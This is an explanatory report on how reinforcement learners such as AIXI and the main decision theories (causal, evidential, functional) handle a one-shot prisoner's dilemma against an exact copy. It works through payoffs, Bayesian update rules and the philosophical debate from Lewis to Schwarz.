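# How reinforcement learners without a self-model fare in games against their own copies

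## What is a twin dilemma, and what is a learner without a self-model?

A twin prisoner's dilemma is a single round of the prisoner's dilemma between two exact copies of one agent. Philosophers have argued about such cases since the late 1960s, because the copies decide alike even though neither can influence the other. Reinforcement learning is the branch of artificial intelligence that studies agents that learn from rewards by trial and error. The ideal learner in its most general theory is AIXI, an uncomputable agent that the computer scientist Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000. AIXI has no self-model, meaning that it predicts everything around it but not itself. This is harmless in chess, but it may matter when the other player is a copy of AIXI, because AIXI could predict the copy's move if it could predict its own.

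### The game and its twin version

In the prisoner's dilemma each of two players cooperates or defects without seeing what the other does. With the payoffs used here, the first number in each cell goes to the player who picks the row:

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Defect** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Defecting earns 3 instead of 2 against a cooperator, and 1 instead of 0 against a defector. Defection is therefore better by one point whatever the other player does, and mutual defection is the game's only Nash equilibrium, an outcome where neither player gains by changing its own move alone. Both players get 1 from mutual defection, but would get 2 if they both cooperated. The table can also be read as giving a player 2 points if the other cooperates, plus 1 point if the player itself defects, which makes later arithmetic easier.

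Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the RAND Corporation devised the prisoner's dilemma in 1950. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* entry, they had two colleagues play it a hundred times in succession, and Albert Tucker later added the story about prison sentences to make it accessible to an audience of psychologists. The entry also points out that playing a hundred rounds is a different problem from playing one, because a player can use its current move to reward or punish earlier ones. In the twin dilemma, the copies meet only once, so they can't do this.

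The classic treatment is by the philosopher David Lewis. Lewis (1979), in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*, did not invent the twins, whom he credits to Robert Nozick's 1969 paper on Newcomb's problem. In that problem a player may take a visible thousand dollars, and also gets a million if a reliable predictor has foreseen that the player will leave the thousand alone. Lewis rewrote the prisoner's dilemma in the same currency. Each prisoner may take a thousand, and each gets a million if and only if the *other* prisoner declines to take theirs. One good way to predict a person is to build a replica of that person, put it in a replica of the predicament and watch. But a fellow prisoner who thinks as you do already is such a replica, so the two puzzles are one puzzle. (Lewis himself thought it rational to defect however alike the partners are. Others disagree.)

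Lewis calculated how closely a replica must resemble the agent before theories that count a move as evidence about the other player disagree with theories that count only its effects. He averaged two probabilities the agent assigns to the replica matching its move, one given that the agent takes the thousand and one given that it declines. The theories disagree when this average exceeds (1 + *r*)/2, where *r* is the value of the thousand divided by the value of the million. For Lewis's sums the threshold is 0.5005, so a resemblance barely better than chance is enough. In the table above, defecting adds 1 and the other's cooperation adds 2, so *r* is one half and the threshold is 0.75, which requires a closer resemblance.

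### What counts as an exact copy

Lewis counted atom-for-atom duplicates, scale models and patterns of beads on an abacus as replicas. For computer programs, the notion can be defined more precisely. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019), a survey of the problems that arise when an agent is part of the world it acts on, describes two robots with the same source code and the same experiences. If their program is deterministic, they make the same move, because the same code on the same input gives the same output. If it uses randomness, they also need the same random bits to guarantee the same move.

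Copies that share a program, input and random bits have *matched moves*. They always make the same move, so only the two cells of the table with equal payoffs can occur, where both cooperate or both defect. Copies that share a program and input but draw their random bits independently have *matched policies*. They cooperate with the same probability, but in any one game one may cooperate while the other defects.

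With these payoffs, the distinction between matched moves and matched policies makes no difference to the average score. If both copies cooperate with probability *p*, each expects 1 + *p* points in either case. But the distinction makes a large difference to what a copy can infer from its own move. Under matched moves, it can infer the other's move with certainty. Under matched policies, if the agent knows that both copies cooperate with probability 0.9, its own move gives it no information about the other's. The probability that their moves match is 0.9 if it cooperates and 0.1 if it defects, so Lewis's average is exactly one half, and the dispute between the theories disappears. Lewis noticed a version of this in a footnote, where he says that partners who are alike in choosing at random present no clash. If the agent is unsure what the shared probability is, its own move does give it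 information about the other's, because the move is a sample from that probability.

The difference between the two cases grows over many rounds. Copies with matched moves receive the same reward from a symmetric game, so they enter the next round with the same history and, by the same reasoning, never diverge. Copies with matched policies diverge the first time their moves differ. One then remembers cooperating and getting 0 while the other remembers defecting and getting 3, and the same program may give different probabilities when working from different memories. Much of what follows depends on which kind of copy is meant, and writers on the subject do not always say. The same is true of *clone games* generally, meaning any symmetric games between copies of one agent.

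Even copies of AIXI, which computes a best action and takes it, can make different moves, because two actions can tie for best. In *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, a doctoral thesis on the theory of AIXI and its relatives, Leike (2016) notes that an agent may break ties in any way, including at random. The tie-breaking method is a detail in a single-player problem, but when copies play each other it determines whether their moves match.

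### The learner

At each time step in reinforcement learning, the agent takes an action *a*, and the environment returns a percept *e*, which consists of an observation and a numerical reward. The history *h* is the list of all actions and percepts so far. A policy is a rule that turns any history into probabilities for the next action. An environment, written ν, is a rule that turns any history, together with the agent's next action, into probabilities for the next percept. The agent aims to maximize its expected total reward, usually with later rewards discounted.

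A game with another player fits into this loop unchanged. In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), a mainly Google team that includes Hutter, treat the policies of all the other players as part of what they call the agent's personal environment. In the twin dilemma, the agent's action is to cooperate or defect, its percept is the payoff, and its copy is part of the environment that turns the action into the payoff.

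The agent doesn't know which environment it faces. A Bayesian learner handles this by keeping a list of candidate environments, each with a weight *w* that expresses how plausible it is, and by predicting with the weighted average. The average is the mixture, ξ:

$$\xi(e \mid h,a)=\sum_{\nu} w(\nu\mid h)\,\nu(e\mid h,a)$$

When a percept arrives, each candidate's weight goes up or down according to how well that candidate predicted it:

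$$w(\nu\mid hae)=w(\nu\mid h)\,\frac{\nu(e\mid h,a)}{\xi(e\mid h,a)}$$

Here *hae* is the old history followed by the new action and percept. Suppose there are two candidates with equal weight. The other player cooperates with probability 0.9 under the first and 0.1 under the second, so the mixture gives cooperation a probability of 0.5. The agent cooperates and receives a payoff of 2, so it can infer that the other player cooperated too. The first candidate gave this a probability of 0.9 and the mixture gave it 0.5, so the first candidate's weight rises from 0.5 to 0.9.

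AIXI is this learner with the list of candidates made as long as computation allows. Its candidates are all the programs that could produce percepts in response to actions, and shorter programs start with more weight. Demski and Garrabrant write its choice rule in full:

$$a_k:=\arg\max_{a_k}\sum_{o_k r_k}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{o_m r_m}\,[r_k+\cdots+r_m]\sum_{q:\,U(q,\,a_1\ldots a_m)=o_1r_1\ldots o_mr_m}2^{-\ell(q)}$$

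The formula is easiest to read from the right. *U* is a universal computer, one that can run any program, and *q* is a program for it. ℓ(*q*) is the program's length in bits, and each extra bit halves the program's weight. The last sum runs over every program that outputs exactly the given observations *o* and rewards *r* when fed the actions *a*₁ to *a*ₘ. The agent learns because this sum leaves out programs that would have produced a different past. The square bracket adds up the rewards from the present step *k* to the final step *m*. The alternating sums and maxima in front describe a plan. At each future step, the agent averages over what it may perceive and picks the best action given what it will have perceived by then. "Arg max" returns the first action of the best plan. No computer can carry out this calculation, and AIXI is not one of the programs in the sum, which causes problems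 when the environment contains a second AIXI.

### Where the self-model is missing

In the update rule, the action *a* appears only to the right of the conditioning bar. Each candidate gives the probability of a percept given an action, but not the probability of the action itself, so the action taken alone is not evidence for or against any candidate. Similarly, AIXI's rule treats actions as inputs to the program *q*, and the agent is free to try any value for them. Leike says explicitly that an environment is not a joint probability distribution over actions and percepts, and he criticises Hutter's older term "conditional semimeasure" for suggesting that it is.

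In the small example above, the weights stayed at one half each when the agent chose to cooperate, and changed only when it received the payoff. A *decoupled agent* is one whose beliefs about the world change with what it perceives but never with what it does.

The alternative is to let each candidate describe a whole world, the agent included. Meulemans and colleagues call such a candidate a universe, λ, and write ρ for the weighted average of universes. A universe assigns probabilities to the agent's actions as well as to its percepts, and so the update has an extra step, which comes before the percept arrives:

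$$w(\lambda\mid ha)=w(\lambda\mid h)\,\frac{\lambda(a\mid h)}{\rho(a\mid h)}$$

The percept then changes the weights in the usual way. The agent's *self-model* is the term ρ(*a* | *h*), its prediction of its own next action. An agent that learns in this way is called an *embedded agent*.

The example comes out differently for an embedded agent. Suppose it gives equal weight to two universes. Both copies cooperate with probability 0.9 in the first and 0.1 in the second, and in each universe they choose independently. If the agent cooperates, the weight of the first universe rises to 0.9, and the predicted chance that the copy cooperates rises from 0.5 to 0.82 (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1) before any payoff arrives. If it defects, that chance falls to 0.18 by symmetry. Either way, the predicted chance that the copy makes the same move is 0.82, which exceeds the threshold of 0.75 set by these payoffs.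 A decoupled agent whose hypotheses describe only the surroundings in these two universes still predicts cooperation with probability 0.5, whichever move it makes.

Demski and Garrabrant illustrate the contrast with two characters. Alexei plays a video game, which he sees on a screen and influences through a controller. He never has to think about himself because he is not in the game. Emmy is inside the world she is trying to improve, and her choice is part of that world. Leike calls Alexei's situation the dualistic model. He says it fits a program playing chess or Go but often misdescribes an agent that is computed by its environment.

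An agent can have a self-model without being embedded. Self-AIXI, a 2023 variant of AIXI by Catt and colleagues, predicts its own actions, but it keeps those predictions in a separate mixture that never affects its beliefs about the environment, so Meulemans and colleagues class it as decoupled. They also acknowledge that a decoupled agent will behave identically to an embedded one if it is given the embedded agent's predictions packaged as a single environment. That environment includes the link between the two players' moves as if it were cause and effect. It therefore matters whether a decoupled learner's prior and experience would ever lead it to such an environment.

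### Playing once

"One-shot" means that the copies play a single round and that nothing later depends on it. This is an awkward demand to make of an agent whose whole definition concerns learning from a long history. If the game is the first thing that ever happens to AIXI, then *k* and *m* are both 1 and, leaving observations aside, its rule shrinks to this:

$$a:=\arg\max_{a}\sum_{r} r\sum_{q:\,U(q,a)=r}2^{-\ell(q)}$$

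Before AIXI has any experience, no program has been ruled out, so its action depends entirely on the starting weights. Those depend on the universal computer *U*, which the theory doesn't specify. Leike proves that an unlucky or adversarial choice of *U* makes AIXI misbehave drastically, even with a lifetime to learn. We therefore can't say what an AIXI with no experience does in the twin dilemma until someone picks a *U*.

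The guarantees that make Bayesian learners attractive are about the long run. The central one, which Meulemans and colleagues take from Blackwell and Dubins (1962), applies when the true environment has positive weight in the mixture, a condition known as a *grain of truth*. The mixture's predictions then converge to the true probabilities as time goes to infinity. The total prediction error along the way is also bounded, and the bound is smaller the more weight the true environment had at the start. But the bound does not determine when the errors occur, so an agent that plays only one game may play it at a time when its predictions are poor.

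There are two ways around this. The agent can play its single game after long experience with other tasks has shaped its weights. Or it can play many rounds while caring only about the current round's reward, which keeps the incentives of the one-shot game and still supplies data. The second approach is easier to analyse, but Leike points out that learners in general only learn the value of the actions they take, so a copy that always defects doesn't learn the value of cooperating.

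Neither route quite reproduces the philosophers' twin dilemma. In Meulemans and colleagues' version, the agent receives conclusive proof before the game that its opponent runs the same algorithm. A decoupled learner treats this proof like any other observation. It can give more weight to the environments that were likely to produce the proof, but none of those environments contains a description of the agent, so none can represent the opponent as the agent's copy.

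## What do decision theories advise against a copy?

Causal, evidential and functional decision theory all tell an agent to choose the act with the highest expected utility. To find it, the agent multiplies the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adds up the results. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, write the shared formula as

$$EU(a)=\sum_j P(a\hookrightarrow o_j)\,U(o_j)$$

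*P*(*a* ↪ *o*) is the probability of outcome *o* in the hypothetical case where the agent does *a*, and *U*(*o*) is the value of that outcome. The theories differ only in how they construct the hypothetical case. Against a copy, they disagree about whether an agent that imagines making a different move should imagine the copy making a different move as well.

### The same game under each theory

An agent following causal decision theory (CDT) compares acts by changing only the act and its effects, holding everything else fixed. The copy is in another room, so the agent treats the copy's move as fixed. If the copy cooperates with probability *q*, cooperating is worth 2*q* and defecting is worth 1 + 2*q*, so defecting is better by one point whatever *q* is. A CDT agent can reach this conclusion even when it is certain that it faces a copy. It then expects both of them to defect and get 1, but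 still thinks defecting was right, because cooperating against a defecting copy would have earned it 0.

Evidential decision theory (EDT) uses ordinary conditional probabilities. The agent chooses whichever move would be better news if it learned that it had made it. If *p* is the probability that the two moves match, cooperating brings 2 with probability *p* and 0 otherwise, for an average of 2*p*. Defecting brings 1 if the moves match and 3 if they don't, for an average of 3 − 2*p*. Cooperation is better news when *p* is above 3/4, the threshold from Lewis's formula for these payoffs. For copies with matched moves *p* is 1, so cooperating averages 2, defecting averages 1, and the agent cooperates.

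Functional decision theory (FDT), which Yudkowsky and Soares proposed, has the agent ask what would happen if its decision procedure gave a different output. They compare the twins to two working calculators on opposite sides of the globe. Neither affects the other, but both show 7336 when someone enters 6288 + 1048, and it would be odd to imagine only one of them showing a different sum. An FDT agent thinks of its copy in the same way, so it cooperates, because each copy gets 2 if their shared procedure outputs "cooperate" and 1 if it outputs "defect".

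| Theory | Value of cooperating | Value of defecting | Move against an exact copy | Points for each copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **CDT** | 2*q* | 1 + 2*q* | Defect | 1 |
| **EDT** | 2*p* | 3 − 2*p* | Cooperate | 2 |
| **FDT** | 2 | 1 | Cooperate | 2 |

The formal difference between CDT and FDT is small. Both use the *do* operation from computer scientist Judea Pearl's work on causation. It sets one variable in a diagram to a chosen value and updates only the variables that can be reached from it along the arrows. A CDT agent applies *do* to its physical act, and an FDT agent applies it to the output of its decision function. In the FDT agent's diagram, arrows lead from that output to both players' moves. Yudkowsky and Soares call this relation *subjunctive dependence* and count causal dependence as a special case.

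FDT and EDT can both recommend cooperation even when the other player might not be a copy. Suppose the other player runs the agent's own procedure with probability *s* and otherwise decides independently. An FDT agent that switches to cooperation loses 1 point but raises the chance that the other player cooperates by *s*, which adds 2*s* points on average. It therefore cooperates when *s* is above one half. An EDT agent does the same here, because it cooperates when the probability of a match is above 3/4, and that probability averages (1 + *s*)/2.

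### Newcomb's problem

In the usual version of Newcomb's problem, box A visibly contains $1,000, and an opaque box B contains either $1,000,000 or nothing. The player may take both boxes or only box B. A predictor who is right 99% of the time has already put the $1,000,000 in box B if and only if she predicted that the player would take only box B.

An EDT agent takes only box B. Given that choice, box B is full with probability 0.99, and the expected total is $990,000. Given that it takes both boxes, the probability falls to 0.01 and the expected total to $11,000. A CDT agent takes both boxes, since the contents of box B are already settled and box A adds $1,000 in either case. An FDT agent takes only box B, for nearly the same reason that it cooperates with its twin, since the predictor used a model of the agent that is something like a twin.

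Lewis got from Newcomb's problem to the prisoner's dilemma by removing what he considered inessential. He argued that the prediction doesn't have to come first, because putting it in the past is only one way of making sure that the player can't affect it. Nobody even has to make a prediction. The million only has to depend on the outcome of some process that *could* have served to predict the player's choice, such as a fellow prisoner's deliberation.

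Lewis gave the same reason for defecting in both problems. A prisoner's partner will defect or not regardless of what the prisoner does, he wrote, so the prisoner is better off defecting. Woodward (2006), in *Why Prisoners' Dilemma is Not a Newcomb Problem*, denies that the two problems are the same. But the players in the twin dilemma are exact copies by definition, so the theories disagree about it whether or not it is also a Newcomb problem.

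### Superrationality

The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter reached the cooperative answer by a different route in a June 1983 *Scientific American* column, reprinted in *Metamagical Themas* (Hofstadter, 1985). He had written to twenty friends and asked each to choose C (cooperate) or D (defect) as their move against all nineteen others. In each pairing, mutual cooperation paid $3 each, mutual defection paid $1 each, and a lone defector got $5 while the cooperator got nothing. Each friend would get $57 if all cooperated and $19 if all defected.

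Hofstadter starts from the claim that reasoning is universal. Two schoolchildren on opposite coasts who divide 507 by 13 will both get 39 without communicating. If reason alone settles what to do in the game, then everyone who reasons correctly will send the same letter, so they should all send C, because that is the better letter for all of them to send. He used the word *superrational* for reasoners who are rational, count on the others to be rational, count on the others to count on it, and so on without end.

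Hofstadter expected people to accuse him of believing in "sympathetic magic". He replied with an example in which the other players' answers to the division problem are in sealed envelopes on your desk. If you first get 49, then find your mistake and change it to 39, the answers in the envelopes stay the same, but your beliefs about them change. In Hofstadter's view, the same is true of the other players' choices to cooperate or defect.

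The result disappointed him. Fourteen friends defected and six cooperated, so each defector got $43 and each cooperator $15. Several cooperators had reasons unrelated to his. One tossed a coin, and another didn't want to go on record as a defector in an international journal. The argument concerns people who know that they all reason in the same way, so the experiment doesn't refute it. The experiment does show how little the argument supports cooperating with twenty clever acquaintances, whereas exact copies satisfy its main premise by construction.

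Hofstadter also asked whether superrational players would do better to choose their moves by throwing dice. If two players each cooperate with probability *x*, each expects 1 + 3*x* − *x*² dollars in his game, which is highest at *x* = 1. Certain cooperation is also best in the game used here, where each expects 1 + *x*. This calculation assumes that a player chooses the shared probability, which is also how an FDT agent reasons. An EDT agent would defect if it knew the probability with which it and its copy each cooperate, since its own move would then be no evidence about the copy's.

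### Where evidential and functional advice part

EDT and FDT can also disagree when two events are correlated for a reason that doesn't involve the agent's decision procedure. The standard example is the smoking lesion, an imaginary case in which smoking doesn't cause cancer, but a hidden lesion causes both cancer and a love of smoking. Suppose smoking is worth 1 point and staying free of cancer is worth 2, and that nine in ten smokers get cancer and one in ten abstainers do.

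The EDT agent conditions on its act, so it values abstaining at 2 × 0.9 = 1.8 and smoking at 1 + 2 × 0.1 = 1.2, and it abstains. The CDT agent has some probability *h* of staying healthy that smoking can't change. It compares 2*h* for abstaining with 1 + 2*h* for smoking, so it smokes. The FDT agent also smokes, because the lesion doesn't compute the agent's decision function and would be the same whatever the function's output.

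Two players' moves can also be correlated through a common cause. Suppose the players reason by different methods, but a hidden condition that inclines people to cooperate tends to affect both or neither, and past pairs have made the same move nine times in ten. The EDT agent takes *p* to be 0.9 and cooperates, for an expected 1.8 instead of 1.2 from defecting. The FDT agent defects, although it would cooperate with a copy whose moves matched its own equally often because both ran the same program.

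Ellery Eells defended EDT in the 1980s by arguing that an agent can usually feel the desire that the lesion produces. Once the agent knows that it wants to smoke, it already has the evidence of the lesion, and smoking adds none. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that this "tickle defence" works for the lesion, though they note that it can also lead an EDT agent to take both boxes in Newcomb's problem. They also call the lesion case badly confused, because if EDT agents never smoke, smoking and lesions aren't correlated among them, and an agent that believes they are has been misinformed. The philosopher Arif Ahmed, who defends EDT, has likewise argued that such medical cases would have to be very unusual.

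Yudkowsky and Soares therefore prefer a blackmail case in which self-knowledge doesn't help. A homeowner has heard a rumour of termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. An honest and accurate predictor learns whether the rumour is true, and sends her a letter demanding $1,000 only if the house is sound and she will pay, or it has termites and she will refuse. When the letter arrives, an EDT agent pays, reasoning that if she pays, the house must be sound, and if she refuses, it must have termites. But paying doesn't affect whether the house has termites. If the chance of termites is *t*, someone who refuses loses $1,000,000 × *t* on average, and someone who pays loses that plus $1,000 whenever the house is sound. CDT and FDT agents both refuse.

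EDT has no such trouble against an exact copy, where it recommends the same move as FDT for different reasons. The one exception is when the agent is already certain of its move. EDT needs the agent to give both moves some probability in advance, because the usual definition of conditional probability doesn't cover conditioning on an event of probability zero. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that an EDT agent that is certain it will defect does defect, whatever the payoffs. Wolfgang Schwarz, a philosopher who had refereed their paper for a journal, rejects this in a post on his blog, *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018). He points out that many writers do not accept that such probabilities are undefined, and he sees no reason why an undefined value should count as lower than any number.

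### Is the twin argument a fallacy?

The twin argument is that my copy will do whatever I do, so we will either both get 2 or both get 1, and since I prefer 2, I should cooperate. The game theorist Ken Binmore calls this the fallacy of the twins. The usual objection is that the argument turns a choice between two moves into a choice between two outcomes. Identical reasoners do make the same move, but this follows from their both working out which move is best, so it can't be used as a premise in working that out. Binmore's *Why all the fuss?* (2015) opens with his mother's habit of asking what would happen if everybody behaved as he did. A child's natural reply is that his behaving badly doesn't make everybody else do so.

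A related objection is that cooperation is unstable, because an agent that has settled on cooperating, and so expects its copy to cooperate, would get 3 instead of 2 by switching to defection. Hofstadter answers that whatever persuades the agent to switch will also persuade the copy, which removes the reason for defecting. Yudkowsky and Soares make the same argument about an agent that is nearly sure box B is full and is tempted to take both boxes. A last-minute change of mind is also an output of the agent's procedure, so a copy that runs the whole procedure will change its mind too.

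Bonanno, in *Counterfactuals and the Prisoner's Dilemma*, looks for exactly where the twin argument could fail. He uses the same payoffs as this report and counts a choice as rational if it is best given the player's preferences and beliefs. A player who believes "if I cooperate the other will cooperate, and if I defect the other will defect" therefore cooperates rationally, so a critic of the argument has to show that the belief is irrational.

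To test the belief, Bonanno builds a model with two possible states, one in which both players cooperate and one in which both defect. The player is in the first state and believes she is, but when she supposes that she defects, she imagines the second. This breaks no rule of logic or of coherent belief revision, but it does break an extra condition, that a player's beliefs about which moves her opponent may be making must stay the same when she supposes a different move of her own. Bonanno draws this condition from writers such as William Harper and Robert Stalnaker, who take it as part of the game's definition that the players choose independently.

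So the charge of fallacy depends on the independence condition. People usually justify the condition by saying that neither player can influence the other, which everyone accepts, Hofstadter included. But defenders of CDT and of its rivals disagree about whether a player may still imagine the two moves changing together, so the condition can't settle that question. The charge is more convincing against people who argue from symmetry alone. Schmidt-Petri maintains that the symmetry of the dilemma already implies that two payoff-maximizing players will behave alike, without any supernatural predictor. That may be true, but two players who both defect also behave alike, so symmetry doesn't imply that if one player had cooperated, the other would have too.

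*Ensuring Two Bird Deaths with One Throw* (Leslie, 1991) imagines a universe whose two halves contain exact doubles. If I throw a stone at a bird, my double must throw one too. Leslie says that I "quasi-cause" the second throw. He grants that this is not true causation, but thinks it is just as good for guaranteeing a result. He also thinks Lewis should have found this persuasive, since Lewis had made similar points. But Lewis had accepted that the copies might be certain to match and had still favored defecting. He judged an act by what it causes, so for him a guarantee without causation gives no reason to act.

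### If defecting is rational, why does it pay less?

Two CDT agents that are copies of each other score 1 point each, while two FDT agents that are copies score 2 each. Causal theorists' standard reply is that the situation rewards irrationality, an argument Yudkowsky and Soares take from James Joyce's 1999 work. On this view, a rational agent in Newcomb's problem finds box B empty because the predictor has penalized it in advance for being rational, and it then does the best it can with what is left. Similarly, a defector in the twin dilemma has an unlucky choice of partner, and would have scored even lower by cooperating.

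Yudkowsky and Soares accept that some problems reward bad theories. A predictor could pay only those agents who always choose whichever option comes first in the alphabet, and nobody would adopt alphabetical decision theory as a result. They argue that Newcomb's predictor is different because she responds only to what the player does, however the player decides, so anyone who reliably leaves box A gets the million. They also think it is circular to call one-boxing irrational, since its rationality is what is in dispute.

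Yudkowsky and Soares support this with an argument about precommitment. A CDT agent would sign a binding contract to take one box if it could do so before the predictor made her prediction, but it would see no point in a contract not to smoke. Similarly, in the twin dilemma, a CDT agent would sign a contract to cooperate just before being copied, if the contract also bound its copy, because signing would cause both to cooperate and raise its payoff from 1 to 2. It would refuse the same contract just after being copied. They consider this a serious fault in a theory of rational choice. Some causal theorists, including Joyce, accept the inconsistency over time and call it rational.

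The argument that defecting is better "whatever the other does" can't settle the disagreement between CDT and FDT, because it assumes CDT's way of constructing hypotheticals, which holds the other player's move fixed while varying one's own. An FDT agent holds fixed the fact that the moves match, which makes cooperation the better choice.

The defence depends heavily on the idea of a fair problem, one where the outcome depends only on how the agent behaves in the problem at hand. Schwarz replies that a causal theorist won't count Newcomb's problem as fair, since the payoff also depends on what is in box B, which the player doesn't control. He finds no neutral definition on which FDT always does better than its rivals. Yudkowsky and Soares themselves admit a difficulty involving a copy. If someone punishes every agent that makes the same move as a particular copy of an FDT agent, the FDT agent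 always loses, while CDT and EDT agents may win. This seems unfair to the FDT agent, but Yudkowsky and Soares know of no general way to turn such a problem into an equivalent one aimed at a different theory.

### Schwarz's other criticisms of FDT

Schwarz calls FDT's advice "insane", though he concedes that this is a weak objection, since neither side can prove its verdict from neutral premises. His stronger point is that we should compare how agents following each theory do across decision problems, without asking how they came to face them. Suppose an agent can pay a blackmailer $1 to avoid ruin. An FDT agent refuses, because agents who refuse are rarely blackmailed. But if the blackmailer misjudges the agent and makes the demand anyway, the FDT agent is ruined, while a CDT agent loses a dollar. Schwarz expects selfish CDT agents to do better in general when the theories are compared this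 way.

One of Schwarz's readers answered that if the blackmailer always predicts correctly, the FDT agent can't be blackmailed. Schwarz replied that he had fallible predictors in mind. He agrees that selfish FDT agents often do better on average across a population, but doesn't think this is the right test. The twin dilemma is an easier case for FDT than blackmail because the agent chooses without seeing the copy's move, so it never has to act against something it can observe.

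In another of Schwarz's cases, a man knows that having children would make his life miserable. He believes that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, he would quite possibly not exist, and he would rather exist miserably than not at all. So FDT recommends having children, which leaves him worse off than a CDT agent in his place. Schwarz objects that an FDT agent considers what would follow if FDT *in general* gave a certain output, including in other people's heads and in the past. The same feature makes an FDT agent cooperate with its twin.

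Schwarz also proposes getting cooperation another way, by building a CDT agent that cares about its copy. If each player adds the other's points to its own, mutual cooperation is worth 4, a mismatch 3 and mutual defection 2, so cooperating is better whatever the other does. Caring slightly more than half as much about the other's points as about one's own is enough. This would be a sensible way to design an agent for a world like ours, but it doesn't answer the original question, which is about players who care only about their own score. Schwarz acknowledges that his caring agent would still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem.

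Schwarz's most technical criticism of functional decision theory (FDT) is about what the agent has to suppose when it weighs its options. If a deterministic procedure outputs "cooperate" on a certain input, it does so as a matter of logic, just as 6288 + 1048 is 7336. To consider defecting, the agent has to suppose that the procedure outputs "defect" on that input, which is mathematically false. Anything follows from a mathematical falsehood, so on that supposition the copy both defects and cooperates. Probabilities revised in this way may also violate the laws of probability. Schwarz wonders why the agent doesn't instead suppose that it is the kind of agent that defects in such cases, which is false but possible.

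Yudkowsky and Soares had already named this as the main drawback of their theory compared with CDT. They regard it as a technical problem, and observe that mathematicians reason comfortably about what would follow if an unproved conjecture were false, even though its falsehood may be contradictory. For now, their formula takes the diagram of dependences as an input. That diagram is easy to draw for the twin dilemma, with one node for the output of the shared procedure and an arrow from it to each player's move. But someone who already knows that the players are copies has to draw it, and Yudkowsky and Soares have no general method for an agent to work it out from experience.

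## What does an AIXI-style agent do against its copy?

To apply functional decision theory, an agent needs a diagram in which its own move and its copy's move come from the same procedure. AIXI has no such diagram, only a list of candidate environments and a rule for reweighting them. It therefore cooperates in a single game only if enough weight goes to environments in which the other player's move depends on its own. The thresholds in this section were calculated for this report by applying that rule to the payoff table, and are not published results.

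### One game

Suppose AIXI already knows the payoffs and has one round left to play. In a candidate environment where the other player cooperates with probability *q* regardless of what AIXI does, defecting is worth one point more than cooperating for any *q*, so AIXI defects for the same reason a CDT agent does. It also defects under a mixture of such environments.

AIXI's list also includes the *mirror environment*, in which the other player's move always equals AIXI's own. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) uses almost the same environment as its example of the simplest possible one. There, the agent outputs a bit and receives the same bit as its reward. Changing the rewards to 2 for cooperating and 1 for defecting gives the twin dilemma as it looks to a player whose copy always matches it.

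AIXI's candidate environments don't include one that contains its actual copy. The candidates are the "lower semicomputable" environments, roughly those whose probabilities a program can approach from below without ever having to finish. AIXI's own choices are harder to compute than that, so, as Meulemans and colleagues point out, an environment that contains a second AIXI falls outside the class. AIXI therefore can't consider the true account of its copy, which is that a separate machine is carrying out the same uncomputable calculation. The mirror avoids that calculation by returning the move AIXI has just made. This misdescribes how the copy works, since AIXI's move doesn't cause the copy's, but as long as the copies' moves have matched, the mirror has made no wrong predictions.

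Let *w* be the weight on the mirror, with the rest on independent opponents who cooperate with average probability *q*. The two moves are worth

$$\text{cooperate: } 2w+(1-w)\,2q \qquad\quad \text{defect: } w+(1-w)(1+2q)$$

The difference is 2*w* − 1, so AIXI cooperates exactly when *w* is above one half, whatever *q* is. An FDT agent cooperates when the probability that the other player runs the same procedure is above one half. AIXI reaches the same threshold by treating the mirror as a world in which cooperating causes the other player to cooperate. A CDT agent with AIXI's beliefs would cooperate too.

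Some AIXI-style agents can't consider the mirror at all. In *Universal Learning of Repeated Matrix Games*, Poland and Hutter (2005) describe a simplified agent for repeated games with two moves, including the prisoner's dilemma. They assume that the opponent chooses without knowing the agent's current move, so each candidate's prediction depends only on earlier rounds. This assumption, which is natural for simultaneous moves, sets *w* to zero. Such an agent always defects in a single prisoner's dilemma, and in a longer series it can cooperate only for the sake of later rounds.

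### Why ordinary experience counts against the mirror

An AIXI that has played only clone games might give the mirror a lot of weight, because the mirror is a very short program. But if an AIXI has spent years in a laboratory with a camera and a robot arm before it meets its copy, the programs that have best predicted its experience are long simulations of a physical world. AIXI's action enters such a simulation at one place, perhaps as a voltage on a wire to the arm, and its effects spread from there under the simulation's ordinary physical laws.

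The program also simulates the other machine, predicting its move from that machine's circuits or from a rule of thumb about how such machines behave. When AIXI compares its options, it runs the program once with "cooperate" as its action and once with "defect". The other machine's predicted move is the same both times, unless a physical signal connects the two machines. AIXI therefore defects.

Turning this program into a mirror takes an extra instruction that overrides the simulated physics at one point and sets the other machine's output to AIXI's action. If the instruction adds 20 bits, the mirror version starts with about a millionth of the weight of the plain version. The mirror adds complexity here because it is an exception inside a realistic environment, though it would be simple as the whole environment.

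Evidence can make up the difference only if the two versions predict different things. If the plain version correctly predicts the other machine's moves, both fit equally well, and the ratio stays at one to a million however long the copies play. If the plain version's predictions are uncertain, the mirror gains weight when the other machine's moves match AIXI's. For example, if the plain version gives each move a probability of one half and every move matches, the mirror's relative weight doubles each round, and the two versions have about equal weight after twenty rounds.

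Another AIXI is uncomputable, so a physical simulation can only approximate what it will do. This favors the hypothesis that the copy mirrors the agent's own moves, but only when the copy's moves are hard to predict. If both copies defect every time, a program can predict their moves without simulating either.

### Many games

Now suppose the copies play repeatedly, and a reward *n* rounds away is multiplied by *gⁿ*, where the discount factor *g* is between 0 and 1. Suppose also that they have defected together for some time, and that AIXI has only two candidates left for the other player, either one that always defects or a mirror, where the mirror has weight *w*. Both candidates predict that the other player will defect if AIXI does, so another round of defection doesn't change the weights. AIXI has to try cooperating to tell the candidates apart.

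If the other player always defects, the trial costs 1 point, once. If it is a mirror, AIXI gains 1 point now and another in every later round, for a discounted total of 1/(1 − *g*). The trial pays when

$$\frac{w}{1-w}>1-g$$

This requires *w* to be above 1/11 at *g* = 0.9 and above 1/101 at *g* = 0.99. At *g* = 0, when only the current round matters, the threshold is again one half.

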